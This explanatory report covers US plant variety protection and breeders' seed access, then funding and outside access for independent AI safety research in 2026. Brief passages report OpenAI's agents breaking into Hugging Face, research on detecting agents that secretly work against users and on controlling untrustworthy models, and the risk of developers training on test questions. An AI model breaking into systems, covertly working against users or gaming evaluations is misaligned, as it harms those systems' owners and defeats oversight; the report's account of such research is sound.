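The Plant Variety Protection Act of 1970 lets anyone use a protected variety for "plant breeding or other bona fide research". A university can buy a company's protected wheat on the day it goes on sale, cross it with its own wheat, and sell a clearly different new variety without paying the company royalties. A breeder may also use a protected corn line to develop a new line, but the exemption doesn't cover repeatedly using the protected line as a parent to produce hybrid seed for sale.

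The exemption lets breeders use a variety but doesn't provide them with its seed. This hardly matters for wheat, because the seed that companies sell is the variety itself. Corn companies sell hybrids and keep the parent lines, so a corn breeder may have the right to use a parent line but no way to get it. Seed companies can also remove the right by contract, and increasingly do.

American patent law has no equivalent exemption. The Congressional Research Service explains that a researcher who uses a patented plant without permission risks damages and a court order to stop. Applicants can deposit seed in a public collection to help meet the patent office's disclosure rules, and the collection must supply samples to anyone once the patent issues. A breeder can therefore obtain a patented line and read a description of it, but cannot lawfully cross it without permission. American courts recognise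 a very narrow exception for experiments. In *Madey v. Duke University* (2002), a federal appeals court held that this exception does not cover research that furthers a university's ordinary business, which includes teaching. Many other countries have a general exception for experiments. A 1990 bill in Congress would have created one in the United States, but it did not pass.

### J.E.M. v. Pioneer

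The difference between the two laws became more important once companies could use both for the same crop. Pioneer's corn bags carried a licence that let buyers use the seed only to grow a crop. Farm Advantage, a farm supply dealer, resold some bags without permission, and Pioneer sued the dealer for infringing 17 patents. The dealer argued that Congress had made the 1970 Act the only way to protect plants grown from seed. If the dealer had won, the research exemption would have covered every such variety.

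In *J. E. M. Ag Supply, Inc. v. Pioneer Hi-Bred International, Inc.* (2001), the Supreme Court ruled for Pioneer, six to two. Justice Clarence Thomas wrote that patent law was broad enough to cover plants, and that Congress had passed the plant laws because it assumed ordinary patents did not cover them. He added that Congress had for years let the Patent Office issue such patents for plants. Justice Stephen Breyer dissented, arguing that the broader patents would override the limited rights Congress had designed for plants.

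In practice, the research exemption now protects breeders only when the owner has no patent and has not imposed a licence that forbids breeding. The Patent Office had issued about 1,800 patents on plants by the time of the ruling. Hubbard's *Seed Privatization and the Path Toward Equitable Exchange* reports that Monsanto and DuPont, Pioneer's owner, filed 60 percent of the applications for patents on plant varieties between 2004 and 2008. Hubbard worked for the Organic Seed Alliance, which campaigns against such patents.

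Supporters of the ruling argue that companies without patents would rely more on secrecy, which leaves the public with no description of the plant and no date when protection ends. This is a fair point about corn parent lines, which companies can keep to themselves, but a weaker one about soybeans, because anyone who buys the seed has the variety.

### What breeders say about access

In 1999 Steven Price of the University of Wisconsin asked public breeders whether companies' property rights interfered with their work. The Congressional Research Service reports that 48 percent had difficulty getting genetic material from companies, 45 percent said this interfered with their research, and 23 percent said it interfered with training graduate students. Difficulty could mean something short of refusal, and Price did not ask whether patents, plant variety protection or secrecy had caused it.

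In one case, a company that had licensed a technology to many other firms refused to license it to Iowa State University, saying that universities could not look after intellectual property properly.

By 2015, 64 percent of the breeders Shelton and Tracy surveyed said that private companies' intellectual property restricted their freedom to work. That is higher than the 1999 figure, but the two surveys asked different questions, so the increase doesn't prove that access had worsened. Shelton and Tracy's survey could also understate the problem, since it included only breeders who were still releasing varieties and missed any who had given up for lack of material. One respondent recalled that in the 1990s a postcard to a company's research director would bring seed by return mail. "Today such seed is simply unavailable," the breeder wrote. Several others said that companies no longer shared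 soybean material at all.

Most of these breeders relied on the public sector. Forty-nine percent got most of their material from other public programmes, and 25 percent got most of theirs from the USDA's national collection. Fewer than 10 percent named private industry as their main source.

But public programmes restrict one another too. Sixty-one percent of the breeders who shared material said that it always or mostly left their institution with a transfer agreement, a contract setting out what the recipient may do. Two-thirds of those who received such agreements said the terms restricted their work. For field crops, Shelton and Tracy estimated how likely an agreement was to restrict each use:

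| Use of the material | Likelihood of a restriction |
|---|---|
| Growing it in field tests | 14% |
| Crossing it and selecting among the offspring | 48% |
| Selling varieties derived from it | 66% |

A breeder may be free to test a plant, and often to cross it, but still need permission to release the result after ten years of work. Blanket research agreements with seed companies similarly allow field trials but not breeding.

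Universities have a financial reason for these terms. The Bayh-Dole Act of 1980 let them own patents on federally funded inventions, and according to Hubbard their annual patents rose from fewer than 300 to more than 3,000. Most public breeders now protect their varieties, though more often with plant variety certificates than with patents. On average, only 26 percent of the royalties went to the breeder's programme, while 30 percent went to the institution and 19 percent to the breeder personally. Each university can earn income by restricting its own material, but breeders everywhere are worse off when all universities do this.

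The 192 breeders in the 2015 survey had still released 3,703 varieties and parent lines over their careers, or about 19 each. Public breeding can continue under these restrictions, but the total does not show how many better varieties breeders could have produced with access to company lines.

### Corn lines after twenty years

Companies must send seed to the USDA when they apply for plant variety protection. The protection originally lasted 18 years and now lasts 20. Once it expires, the USDA supplies the seed free if no patent still covers the line. Beckett, Morales and colleagues counted 283 corn lines whose certificates had expired by the end of 2012 (*Genetic relatedness of previously Plant-Variety-Protected commercial maize inbreds*, 2017). They came from 28 companies, and Pioneer had owned nearly 40 percent of the lines.

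The yield figures in *Heterotic Patterns of Temperate and Tropical Maize by Ear Photometry* allow a rough estimate of the yield lost to the delay. American corn yields have risen by about 119 kilograms a hectare each year since the mid-1950s, and breeding accounts for about half of that. At that rate, breeding would add about 1,190 kilograms a hectare over 20 years, or 11 percent of the average yield in 2015–2019. Few farmers would buy a hybrid that yielded 11 percent less than its rivals, so lines whose protection has expired are more useful as parents for further breeding than as parents of hybrids for immediate sale.

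Pedigrees suggest that corn lines whose legal protection has expired are good parents. Beckett and colleagues cite an analysis of 305 corn lines that breeders registered between 2004 and 2008. Three lines whose protection has since expired supplied about 31 percent of those newer lines' ancestry. *Diversity and heterotic patterns in North American proprietary dent maize germplasm* used the pedigrees of 2,392 protected lines and also concluded that expired lines are elite, relevant breeding material. But companies already have the descendants of these lines, so a public breeder who starts from the ancestors has to repeat some of the companies' work.

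The expired lines also resemble one another. *Comprehensive genotyping of the USA national maize inbred seed bank* describes the Corn Belt's breeding lines as closely related and the expired lines as coming from an even narrower group. An earlier analysis sorted most of the expired lines into six clusters, each centered on a well-known public line.

Field trials have given mixed results. *Identification of heterotic patterns between expired proprietary, NDSU, and industry short-season maize* describes trials of 24 lines whose legal protection has expired and that flower early enough for North Dakota. Researchers crossed them with 12 lines from North Dakota State University and seven current company lines, then compared the hybrids with five commercial ones in 2011 and 2012. Two hybrids with one university parent and one expired parent yielded about as much as the best commercial hybrid, but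 the researchers found most of the expired lines too genetically narrow to be immediately useful.

They proposed cutting protection from 20 years to five. By the estimate above, that would reduce the yield gap from 11 percent to about 3 percent. Companies would also have less time to recover their costs and could respond by relying on patents, which last 20 years from filing and have no breeding exemption.

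The lines may be more useful in places where companies never sold them. *Yield and combining ability of temperate ex-PVP introgressed and tropical maize* (Aleri, Gowda and colleagues, 2026) describes how breeders at the International Maize and Wheat Improvement Centre crossed drought-tolerant African-adapted corn with eight American lines whose legal protection had expired. They then crossed the offspring back to the African-adapted parents, so about a quarter of the ancestry was American. They chose 15 of the 324 new lines for trials in Kenya in 2015. With enough water, hybrids from the new lines averaged 7.64 tonnes a hectare, compared with 6.94 for hybrids from six tropical lines. Under drought, both groups yielded about 1.9 tonnes.

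The 10 percent gain is probably more than a typical expired line would add, because the breeders had already picked the best 15 of 324. The gain still shows that old company lines can improve corn in a region where the average farm harvests only about 2 tonnes a hectare. The breeders made the first crosses around 2008, so using the free material still took years of paid work.

### Gene banks and exotic corn

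The material in gene banks is much more varied than the expired lines. The USDA's national collection keeps seed from around the world and is the main source for a quarter of the breeders in the 2015 survey. Eleven international farm research centres in the CGIAR network hold collections under agreements with the seed treaty (CGIAR, 2025).

Stored seed slowly dies, so staff must regularly grow some of it to produce a fresh supply. War and disasters also threaten collections. In 2025 the treaty's secretariat reported emergency support for gene banks in countries including Ukraine, Yemen and Sudan.

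Even healthy seed may not be very useful right away. Many tropical corn varieties flower too late in Iowa's long summer days to ripen before frost, so a breeder has to spend years moving a few useful genes into adapted plants. Companies neglected this slow step in British wheat after the sale of the Plant Breeding Institute.

The Germplasm Enhancement of Maize project shares the work of breeding with exotic corn among American companies, universities and the USDA, which coordinates the project. Companies cross exotic corn with their private lines and contribute the offspring to the project. Members then select among the plants and test them in their own nurseries and fields, and the project releases the best lines publicly.

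A company can join without handing over its parent line. It contributes half of the line's genes, mixed with exotic ones, and in return can use crosses that other members have made. Public breeders get some current company genetics without waiting 20 years. The project therefore addresses the access problem better than the expired lines do, but only for exotic crosses and only while companies find it worthwhile to contribute.

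### The seed treaty

The International Treaty on Plant Genetic Resources for Food and Agriculture, adopted in 2001, sets up similar sharing of seed between countries. Its 155 members share collections of 35 groups of food crops and 29 forage species. A breeder who wants seed signs a standard contract instead of negotiating with each country. The breeder may use the seed to develop new varieties, but may not claim rights that stop others from getting the same seed in the form the breeder received it.

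The contract, which the members adopted in 2006, also asks breeders to return some of the benefit. *Summary of the Eleventh Session of the Governing Body* (Tsioumani, Muzurakis and colleagues, 2025) describes two ways to pay. Under the first, a company pays 0.77 percent of its sales of a product that contains treaty material, but only if it restricts others from using that product for research and breeding. Under the second, it pays 0.5 percent of its sales of the whole crop, whether or not its products contain treaty material.

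Suppose a company sells $200 million of wheat seed a year, including $20 million of a new variety containing treaty material. Under the first option, it owes $154,000 a year if it patents the variety and prevents others from breeding with it, and nothing if it leaves the variety open to other breeders. The second option would cost $1 million a year. The second option saves a company money only if restricted varieties containing treaty material make up more than about 65 percent of its sales of the crop.

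Spain, speaking for the European members, told the governing body in 2025 that mandatory payments from users made up only 2 percent of contributions to the treaty's Benefit-sharing Fund, which supports conservation and breeding projects. This share could be low even if no company evaded payment. A company that sells a variety under plant variety protection, without a patent or a restrictive licence, lets others breed with it and so owes nothing. Breeders can also avoid the contract by using their own collections or lines whose legal protection has expired. And a variety that requires payment may take ten years or more to reach the market.

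Companies could still have paid voluntarily, but like farmers without a levy, each was better off leaving the cost to others. A draft resolution in 2025 noted that companies had made no voluntary contributions in 2024–2025, but delegates deleted that sentence at the request of the United States.

The fund's latest round supports 28 projects worth $11 million. In 2025 delegates discussed a fundraising target of $6–8 million and a Brazilian proposal for $8–12 million, but agreed on neither. Australian grain growers alone pay more than A$200 million a year through their compulsory levy.

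Governments began trying to raise users' payments in 2013. When they met in Lima in November 2025, after 14 working group meetings, they still disagreed on three main points:

- **How users pay.** Developing countries wanted every user to take out a subscription. Many rich countries wanted to keep the choice of paying for single products.
- **Genetic data.** A breeder who has a plant's DNA sequence may be able to use its genes without ever requesting the seed. Many rich countries opposed covering this data in the contract because nobody had agreed on a definition.
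- **Which crops to share.** Most developing countries were uncomfortable with extending the treaty to all food and farm crops, and cited their sovereignty over their own plants.

The subscription proposal would have addressed the main weakness in the current contract, which is that the fund's income depends on tracing treaty material through years of crosses and on whether a company restricts its variety. Users would have paid for access instead.

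On the last evening the Swiss chair, Alwin Kopše, proposed adopting a new contract and leaving its payment rates for the next session. Many developing countries objected that they had received a complex legal text late, in English only, after closed negotiations. *Seed Treaty* (Ramakrishnan and Fernandez Pradel, 2025), written for the campaigning group Third World Network, argues that the proposal clearly favoured rich countries. The proposal would at least have asked poor countries to accept a contract before they knew what companies would pay. Switzerland defended the 12-year process as open, and the United States said it had no mandate to continue if members did not adopt the contract. Treaty members make decisions by consensus, so the 2006 terms still apply.

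### Open-source seed

The Open Source Seed Initiative asks much less of governments. The sociologist Jack Kloppenburg, who had criticised companies' control of hybrid corn, helped found it with plant breeders and farmers. Participating breeders release varieties with a pledge that anyone may grow, save, sell or breed from the seed, provided they don't restrict anyone else's use of it or its descendants. Hubbard calls the aim a "protected commons". If the seed were simply put in the public domain, a company could breed from it and patent the result.

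Breeders have pledged mostly vegetable varieties, many from small independent programmes. The initiative considered a formal licence but chose the short pledge, which is easier to print on a seed packet and much harder to enforce. Universities that depend on royalties and breeders who need company lines with restrictive terms have little reason to join. The pledge can keep new varieties available, but it doesn't give public breeders access to the corn and soybean lines they say they are missing.

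## Who pays for independent AI safety research in 2026

No law makes AI companies or their customers pay for outside safety research the way Australian law makes grain growers pay for variety trials. Most of the money comes from wealthy donors. Coefficient Giving gave about 70 percent of the known philanthropic grant money in 2025. Funders expect much more money soon, largely from people who own shares in OpenAI and Anthropic, two of the developers whose models outside researchers examine.

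### The largest funders

The most useful public list of funders is Manifund's *AI Safety Funder Bulletin* (2026), last updated on 1 November. Manifund, a website where donors choose projects to fund, is itself one of the 13 funders listed. The table gives the bulletin's figures in millions of dollars. Some come from published grants, and others are Manifund's best guesses.

| Funder | 2025 | Expected in 2026 | Basis of the 2026 figure |
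|---|---|---|---|
| Coefficient Giving | 409 | 1,000 | Budget for all catastrophic risks, not only AI |
| Longview Philanthropy | 60 | 200 | Target in hiring materials it has since removed |
| Survival and Flourishing Fund | 35 | 64 | Grants from its main 2026 round |
| Macroscopic | 30 | 100 | Upper limit, including causes other than AI |
| AI Safety Tactical Opportunities Fund | 15 | 40 | Private communication |
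| Schmidt Sciences | 10 | 20 | Estimate |
| OpenAI Foundation | 0 | 250 | Estimate |
| Astralis Foundation | Not given | 100 | Its own year-end target |
| Lightcone Commons | 0 | 45 | Its forecast for its first round |
| Four smaller funders | 7 | 33 | Mostly estimates from grants so far |
| Total | 566 | 1,852 | |

Coefficient Giving, called Open Philanthropy until November 2025, mainly gives away the fortune of Cari Tuna and Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook. Longview advises rich donors on where to give. The Survival and Flourishing Fund distributes money from the investor Jaan Tallinn and, since 2026, from Moskovitz as well. The OpenAI Foundation is the nonprofit that owns about a quarter of OpenAI.

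Coefficient's $409 million is 72 percent of the 2025 total. Astralis spent more than $30 million in its first 18 months, perhaps some of it in 2025, and the Future of Life Institute, which Manifund left out of the table, made $7 million in grants. Adding all of that money would lower Coefficient's share to 68 percent. Coefficient's figure also includes $85 million from a fund for catastrophic risks in general, and excluding that fund instead would lower the share to 67 percent.

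Coefficient's public database also omits some of its grants. In September 2026, Coefficient said it had committed $351 million in 2025 to technical AI safety, security and training people for the field, but the database shows only $324 million for its entire AI fund. With the higher figure, Coefficient's share of the money would be 74 percent. Its share is between two-thirds and three-quarters on all of these counts.

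Much of this money does not pay for research. Coefficient Giving's technical AI safety grants rose from $46 million in 2024 to $157 million in 2025, according to its *2025 Letter from the CEO* (2026). The rest of its AI money went to other work, such as policy and training.

### Why the 2026 total is less certain

The 2026 figures add up to more than three times the 2025 total, but many of them are hoped-for amounts. The largest, $1 billion from Coefficient, covers every catastrophic risk Coefficient works on, including engineered pandemics. In March its chief executive, Alexander Berger, warned that its AI giving might not increase dramatically this year.

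Manifund's notes allow a rough estimate of what Coefficient has committed to AI. By mid-October its database listed $287 million of 2026 grants from the two funds. Manifund found three more grants that the database did not include:

- $160 million to an organisation called Resolution
- more than $70 million over two years to Redwood Research, a nonprofit that studies how to control AI models that may not be trustworthy
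- $10 million for an institute that the mathematician Jacob Tsimerman is setting up

Together these come to about $527 million, counting the whole two-year grant. If every other funder met its target, Coefficient would supply about 38 percent of the 2026 money. Its dominance may therefore be shrinking, but only if newer funders, above all the OpenAI Foundation, make the grants they have promised.

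Some money also appears twice in the table. Coefficient gave BlueDot Impact, a training organisation, $25.6 million in 2025, and BlueDot now makes grants of its own. Manifund does not expect this kind of overlap to change the overall picture much.

The same donor can also give through several funders. Moskovitz provided $29 million of the Survival and Flourishing Fund's $63 million main round and pledged about $5 million to the first round of Lightcone Commons, a new scheme in which evaluators send grant recommendations to several donors at once. Funding would therefore look more concentrated if counted by donor than by organisation. But Coefficient no longer relies entirely on Moskovitz and Tuna. Other donors supplied more than $200 million of the roughly $1 billion it directed to all causes in 2025.

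### What one large funder means for researchers

A researcher whose question does not interest Coefficient has few other places to apply. Coefficient asks for proposals on topics it has chosen, and it finds most of its grants through its own research. Only six of the 13 funders accept general applications, and in 2025 those six gave $42 million, about 7 percent of the total.

Berger warned his staff about this danger in the March letter, telling them not to assume that they had all the answers or treat grantees "almost like subcontractors". But nothing outside Coefficient prevents this, and the field would be safer with a second funder of similar size that disagreed with Coefficient about what to study.

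Concentrated funding has had some advantages, including speed that a government programme would have struggled to match. In early 2025, Coefficient decided that a lack of money and people was holding back technical research. It published a detailed call for proposals and simplified its approval process, and its technical grants more than tripled within the year.

Researchers try to protect themselves by raising money from several funders. FAR.AI, a nonprofit that tests AI models for weaknesses, received commitments of more than $30 million in 2025. *FAR.AI Secures Over $30 Million in Multi-Funder Support* (2026) names five principal supporters, including Coefficient, Schmidt Sciences and a fund that AI companies helped to set up, and argues that having a variety of funders protects the organisation's independence. FAR.AI did not publish how much each one committed, so outsiders cannot tell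 whether it could survive losing the largest.

Researchers who refuse company money can still lose donor funding over what they say. In October 2026 the Survival and Flourishing Fund withdrew a grant recommendation because of the recipient's public statements, which it called objectionable and disturbing.

### Public money

The UK AI Security Institute, a government research body, created the Alignment Project to fund outside work on making AI systems act as people intend. OpenAI's *Advancing independent research on AI alignment* puts the fund at more than £27 million, or about $36 million. OpenAI contributed £5.6 million, at most about a fifth of the total. Other backers include Anthropic, Microsoft, Amazon's cloud business and several philanthropic funders. Only OpenAI's contribution is public, so the government's share is unclear.

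Projects usually receive between £50,000 and £1 million, and some also get computing power. Topics include game theory, cognitive science and cryptography. OpenAI argues that developers are best placed to do research that needs the newest models and a lot of computing power, while outsiders are better at exploring unfamiliar ideas. This division of labour is reasonable, but it also suits OpenAI, because a study of game theory is unlikely to find a fault in its products. Seed companies similarly funded studies of whether a crop worked more often than studies of how soon insects would become resistant to it.

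In the United States, AI Forge pays universities to study how to understand, control and test AI models. The defence research agency DARPA and the National Science Foundation run it with the government's AI standards centre. Each award is about $1.5 million for one year, and it would take more than 270 of them to match Coefficient's AI grants in 2025. One year of funding is too short to keep a research group together, though a useful AI experiment takes far less time than breeding a new wheat variety.

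Governments also employ safety researchers directly, but Berger told Smith (2026), in *Coefficient Giving’s CEO on Silicon Valley $40 billion philanthropy boom*, that government AI institutes had struggled to keep their staff. Coefficient also has trouble hiring grantmakers, because safety jobs at large AI companies can pay millions of dollars a year.

### Company money

AI companies' main joint effort to fund independent safety research is small. Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded the Frontier Model Forum, an industry association, and in October 2023 helped start its AI Safety Fund with a little over $10 million, part of it from charities and Jaan Tallinn. The fund supports research on the risks of the most capable models, including tests by outsiders.

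An outside organisation, the Meridian Institute, ran the AI Safety Fund at first. Meridian announced in June 2025 that it was closing, and the Frontier Model Forum took over. According to the Forum's *Announcement of New AI Safety Fund Grantees*, 11 projects out of more than 100 proposals received a total of over $5 million. One grant went to Apollo Research, which is building tools to detect AI agents that secretly work against their users.

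The Forum published that list in December 2025 and has named no new grantees since. Frontier Model Forum's *AI Safety Fund* says the remaining money will go to narrowly defined projects on urgent problems. According to Manifund, the fund appears to be winding down. If it is, four of the richest companies in the field will have let their shared fund for independent research run out after about three years, though they could have refilled it at little cost. As with the seed treaty's fund, each company can leave it to others to pay.

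Other companies give separately. In October 2026 the chip maker Nvidia promised British researchers computing power it valued at $250 million over five years. That could help a group that has staff but no computers, though it will not cover salaries. Mercor, which supplies human experts to AI developers, offered $5 million for safety research.

Anthropic announced a much larger fund in October 2026, but outside safety research is not its stated purpose. Anthropic's *Investing in the public benefit* (2026) says the company will commit 5 percent of its shares, subject to stockholders' approval, to a wholly owned fund. Possible uses include donations to nonprofits and help for workers who lose jobs to AI. The company will keep its own safety research in-house because that work has "for-profit value" as well as public benefit. Safety research with no commercial value is therefore the least likely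 to be done at Anthropic and most needs outside funding.

### The OpenAI Foundation

The OpenAI Foundation could become larger than every other funder on the list. In January, The Chronicle of Philanthropy's *Why the $130 Billion OpenAI Foundation Has Other Nonprofits on Edge* (2026) reported that it had $130 billion in assets, most of which was its 26 percent stake in OpenAI. The foundation is legally a public charity, so it does not have to pay out 5 percent of its assets each year (about $6.5 billion), as most American foundations must.

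In June 2026 the Foundation said it was finalising more than $130 million in grants for "AI resilience", its programme on biological and cyber threats, the safety of AI models, and young people. By late September it had announced $815 million in commitments across all its programmes and paid out nearly $200 million. By 1 November it had not published a list of the AI resilience grants, so Manifund's estimate of $250 million for AI safety in 2026 is hard to check. Only part of that money would pay for work on the safety of AI models themselves.

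Critics object more to the OpenAI Foundation's board than to the pace of its grants. In January, all but one of the Foundation's board members also sat on the company's board. Judith Bell of the San Francisco Foundation contrasted this with the 1990s, when Californian health insurers that became for-profit companies had to put their charitable assets into separately governed foundations. Bret Taylor, who chairs OpenAI's board, argues that the link helps charity because the Foundation's shares in the company gain value as it succeeds.

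Taylor is right that a valuable stake can pay for more grants. But the same people would have to decide whether to fund a study that could damage OpenAI, and no public record yet shows them doing so. When OpenAI itself offered $2 million in late 2025 for research on the harms of AI, some critics called it "grantwashing" because they feared that small company grants would give researchers conflicts of interest and leave the largest risks unexamined.

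### Budgets that follow AI share prices

Much of the expected new money is still in shares. Nan Ransohoff of the payments company Stripe estimated in May 2026 that the OpenAI Foundation, Anthropic's founders and its employees together held about $370 billion for charity. Giving away a tenth of that each year would release about $37 billion. Most would go to other causes, but if 2 percent went to AI safety, the field would receive $740 million a year, more than the 2025 total in Manifund's table. If the shares lost half their value, that amount would fall to $370 million.

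TNW's *The nonprofit that investigated OpenAI’s rogue agents runs on a $36m grant* argues that this makes outside scrutiny "a derivative of frontier AI valuations", and that if valuations fell, budgets would shrink just as the case for scrutiny grew stronger. The worry is most convincing if an accident causes the fall, because investors would be selling just when researchers most needed money to investigate it. If high borrowing costs caused the fall instead, companies might build new models more slowly, which would also reduce the work for outside researchers.

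The sums can change quickly. Bomey (2026), in *Nvidia shares plunge as Anthropic can't stop the AI selloff*, reported that Nvidia lost 47.5 percent of its value between 6 October and 20 November 2026, while the Nasdaq index lost 17.9 percent. Anthropic listed its shares on 19 November at $83 each, which valued the company at $1.5 trillion. Its seven founders have pledged to give away 80 percent of their shares, and Pollard (2026), in *Anthropic's record IPO raises hopes for a charitable windfall*, valued that portion at $112 billion.

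Anthropic ended its first day of trading worth about $1.76 trillion. Five days later its shares were trading below the offer price, according to Reuters' *Anthropic breaks below US$83 IPO price as debut rally unravels* (2026). Nolan (2026) reported in *Inside Anthropic's culture clash* that the company's value had fallen closer to $1 trillion by 28 November. At a $1 trillion valuation, the founders' pledge would be worth about $75 billion.

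Then the shares recovered, even though AI stocks had generally fallen. MarketWatch's *Anthropic is getting fast-tracked into the Nasdaq-100* (2026) described them as "on a tear" on 3 December. A Chinese market report, 每日经济新闻's *Anthropic股价盘中创上市新高后迅速转跌 跌幅扩大至5.5%* (2026), says they reached a record $124.17 the next day, then fell to $114.44 within minutes. At the record price, the founders' pledge would have been worth about $168 billion.

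These swings have probably not cost any safety researcher a grant yet. Many Anthropic employees cannot sell or give away most of their shares until spring 2027, so the share price then will matter more. Manifund's list dates from the middle of the autumn price drop, and most of the funders that gave figures for both years expected to give more in 2026 than in 2025. Coefficient's current budget comes mainly from a fortune made at Facebook, so it depends less on the two developers, though Facebook's owner, Meta, also builds AI models.

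A funder can prepare for a fall in income by selling some shares early and holding cash or other investments. Australia's grain research fund keeps a reserve for droughts. The OpenAI Foundation's reserve is mostly OpenAI shares, so it would lose value at the same time as the Foundation's income fell. For this reason, Eyes on OpenAI, a coalition of more than 60 nonprofits and other groups, wants the Foundation to diversify.

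One rule ties Anthropic's fund more closely to the company's share price. The board may add another 2 percent of the company's shares each time its value rises 50 percent above a set baseline. If Anthropic were worth $1 trillion at the baseline, the fund's first 5 percent would be worth $50 billion. If the company's value rose to $1.5 trillion and the board added the 2 percent, the fund's 7 percent would be worth $105 billion, more than twice as much.

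Share ownership also gives donors a reason to dislike bad findings about the company. Suppose an Anthropic employee owns $100 million in shares and gives $2 million to a group that tests the company's models. If the group finds a serious fault and the shares fall by 5 percent, the employee loses $5 million, more than the donation. Many employees would still want to know about the fault, since a lot of them joined because they worried about AI. But a researcher who hopes for a second grant has reason to think about the donor's loss.

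### How funders limit conflicts of interest

Funders handle this problem in several ways. Some change what they own, some refuse certain donors, and some let others choose the grants.

| Arrangement | Who chooses the grants | Remaining weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Coefficient gives away shares in AI companies it invests in | Coefficient | Its other donors may own AI shares |
| Astralis refuses money from major AI companies and their employees | Astralis | It gives up the fastest-growing source of money |
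| AI companies pay into the Alignment Project | UK AI Security Institute | Companies can stop paying |
| AI companies pay into the AI Safety Fund | Frontier Model Forum | The companies founded the Forum |
| OpenAI Foundation owns part of OpenAI | Its board | Its board is nearly the same as the company's |

In October 2026 Coefficient said that it and Good Ventures, Moskovitz and Tuna's foundation, would by default keep no stake in the for-profit AI and biosecurity companies they invest in. They donate the shares to the Against Malaria Foundation, which buys mosquito nets. Coefficient wants its AI policy funding to be independent of any financial interest in the companies the policy would affect. The malaria charity gains if AI shares rise, but it does not fund AI research, so its financial interest should not affect what researchers study.

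Moskovitz was also an early investor in Anthropic. Pollard reports that the couple moved their Anthropic stake into a nonprofit in 2025 to avoid profiting personally, but have not disclosed which one. Outsiders therefore cannot check who controls the shares or what the nonprofit will do with them. The rule also does not cover other donors. Smith describes Coefficient as a favourite of Anthropic executives, and if many Anthropic employees give through it, their shares could affect its budget even though it owns none itself.

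Astralis has the stricter rule. It takes no money from major AI companies, their employees, governments or political parties active in AI policy, and it pools gifts from more than a dozen donors so that none dominates. The rule does not explicitly exclude outside investors in AI companies, who would also lose money after a damaging finding. Astralis has still grown, and by August it had raised more than $60 million for 2026. But it mainly works on building up AI safety in Europe and Asia. A whole field following the same rule would have to do without most of the money Ransohoff expects.

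The Alignment Project accepts company money but gives the companies no say in the grants. OpenAI says its contribution does not influence how the Project chooses what to fund. Guillemaud and colleagues proposed a similar arrangement for crop research. Unlike Coefficient's rule, this arrangement works even when the funder has a strong interest in the result, but it is less stable, because a company that dislikes the research can stop paying.

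The AI Safety Fund began in a similar way but lost its main protection when Meridian, its administrator, closed. The Forum now chooses the projects, and it answers to the developers whose models the research concerns. It may choose as fairly as Meridian did, and there is no evidence that it has favoured the companies. But because the fund depended on one administrator for its independence, it needed a plan for replacing that administrator, as would any fund set up the same way.

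Even well-designed rules cannot remove every connection in such a small field. In 2026 the Survival and Flourishing Fund invited nine outside organisations to give opinions on 30 to 35 disputed grants. One was FAR.AI, which counts the fund among its main supporters. The panel cannot approve or veto grants, which limits the influence of such connections. Berger disclosed in the March letter that his wife works at MATS, a training programme for AI safety researchers that Coefficient has supported since 2019. The disclosure lets others take that connection into account when they judge Coefficient's funding decisions.

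### The case for philanthropy and its critics

Berger defends philanthropy by arguing that nobody else would have acted in time. He told Smith that building safeguards suits donors because governments move more slowly and people "don't necessarily want" companies "regulating themselves". He called donor-funded research a public good and said that organisations like Redwood would clearly not exist without donors. He also expects regulators to hire some of these researchers later.

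The MATS programme is his best example. Coefficient gave it $250,000 in 2019, when it was a side project with no full-time staff. Its first group had five fellows, and it now trains about 100 at a time, several times a year. It reports that more than 80 percent of its former fellows work full-time in AI safety. Some of them might have entered the field anyway, but few other funders were interested when Coefficient began.

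Redwood's experience also supports his argument. When OpenAI's agents broke into the AI platform Hugging Face in July 2026, OpenAI brought in researchers from Redwood and METR, another nonprofit, to investigate. Redwood had received a $36.6 million grant from Coefficient the previous November, so it already had the staff, whereas a government that started hiring in July would have been too late.

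Berger also argues that donors should support causes that neither markets nor a majority of voters will fund. This explains why philanthropy funded the research first, when few people took the risks seriously. It is a weaker reason for philanthropy to remain the main funder now that governments run AI institutes and his own organisation expects regulation. He described philanthropy's role as paying for public goods "before the government is ready to regulate".

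TNW argues critically that the money comes from the same few companies, whether as founders' shares, employees' shares or corporate budgets. That overstates the case for 2025, when most of the money came from wealth made from Facebook, but it could become true if the expected increase in donations happens. Berger rejects the idea that Coefficient is becoming "the Anthropic Foundation". He also says he has no idea how much its new donors will give, because they are individuals making separate decisions.

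Those decisions may become harder as parts of the safety field turn against Anthropic. More than 100 people protested outside its headquarters on the day it listed its shares. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI safety researcher, told Nolan that many researchers thought Anthropic was the company most likely to cause a catastrophe. Anthropic's employees may soon become the field's largest donors, and nobody yet knows how many will fund researchers who criticise their employer.

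Money also cannot buy permission to look inside a company. Coefficient's grant paid for Redwood's staff, but OpenAI decided whether to let them in.

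## What outside researchers may test in frontier AI models

In the summer of 2026 OpenAI let three outside researchers into its offices, but most people who study a frontier model have the same access as any other customer. They type a request and read the answer, and the model stays on the company's computers. A few get more access, and the kind they get largely determines which questions they can answer.

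| Access | What a researcher can do | What stays out of reach |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary use through a chat page or programming interface | Show that a model fails on certain requests and estimate how often | The cause of the failure, and models the company does not sell |
| Special research access | Test a model before release or without its safety filters | Usually the training methods and internal records |
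| Inspection on company premises | Read internal records, question staff and check the company's claims | Whatever the company withholds |
| Downloadable weights | Run, take apart and retrain the model without asking anyone | The most capable models, which companies rarely release this way |

Weights are the numbers a model learns during training. Anyone who has them, and enough computing power, can run the model.

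### What each kind of access can show

Ordinary access is enough to prove that a failure exists, but rare failures are much harder to find. If a model misbehaves in one conversation in 10,000, a researcher who runs 1,000 conversations has about a 10 percent chance of seeing it, and needs about 30,000 for a 95 percent chance. At $5 a conversation, a plausible price when an AI agent works on a long task, 30,000 conversations would cost $150,000. A developer with 10 million customer conversations would already have about 1,000 examples.

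A developer can change an AI model between tests, whereas a bag of seed stays the same after a scientist buys it. *How Is ChatGPT's Behavior Changing over Time?* (Chen, Zaharia and Zou, 2023) reports that OpenAI's GPT-4 correctly judged whether numbers were prime 84 percent of the time in March 2023 and 51 percent in June. Other researchers suspected that the model had lost no ability and had only switched from usually guessing "prime" to usually guessing "not prime", but nobody outside OpenAI could look inside the two versions to check.

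A developer can also withdraw a model. In March 2023 OpenAI gave three days' notice that it was closing access to Codex, a code-writing model that about a hundred academic papers had used. After researchers complained that nobody could repeat those studies, OpenAI kept Codex available to them through a research programme.

An AI developer can also read what researchers send to its models. Crop scientists worried that a seed company could start preparing a rebuttal if it knew their hypothesis. An AI developer could train its next model on the test questions, and a good score would then mean very little.

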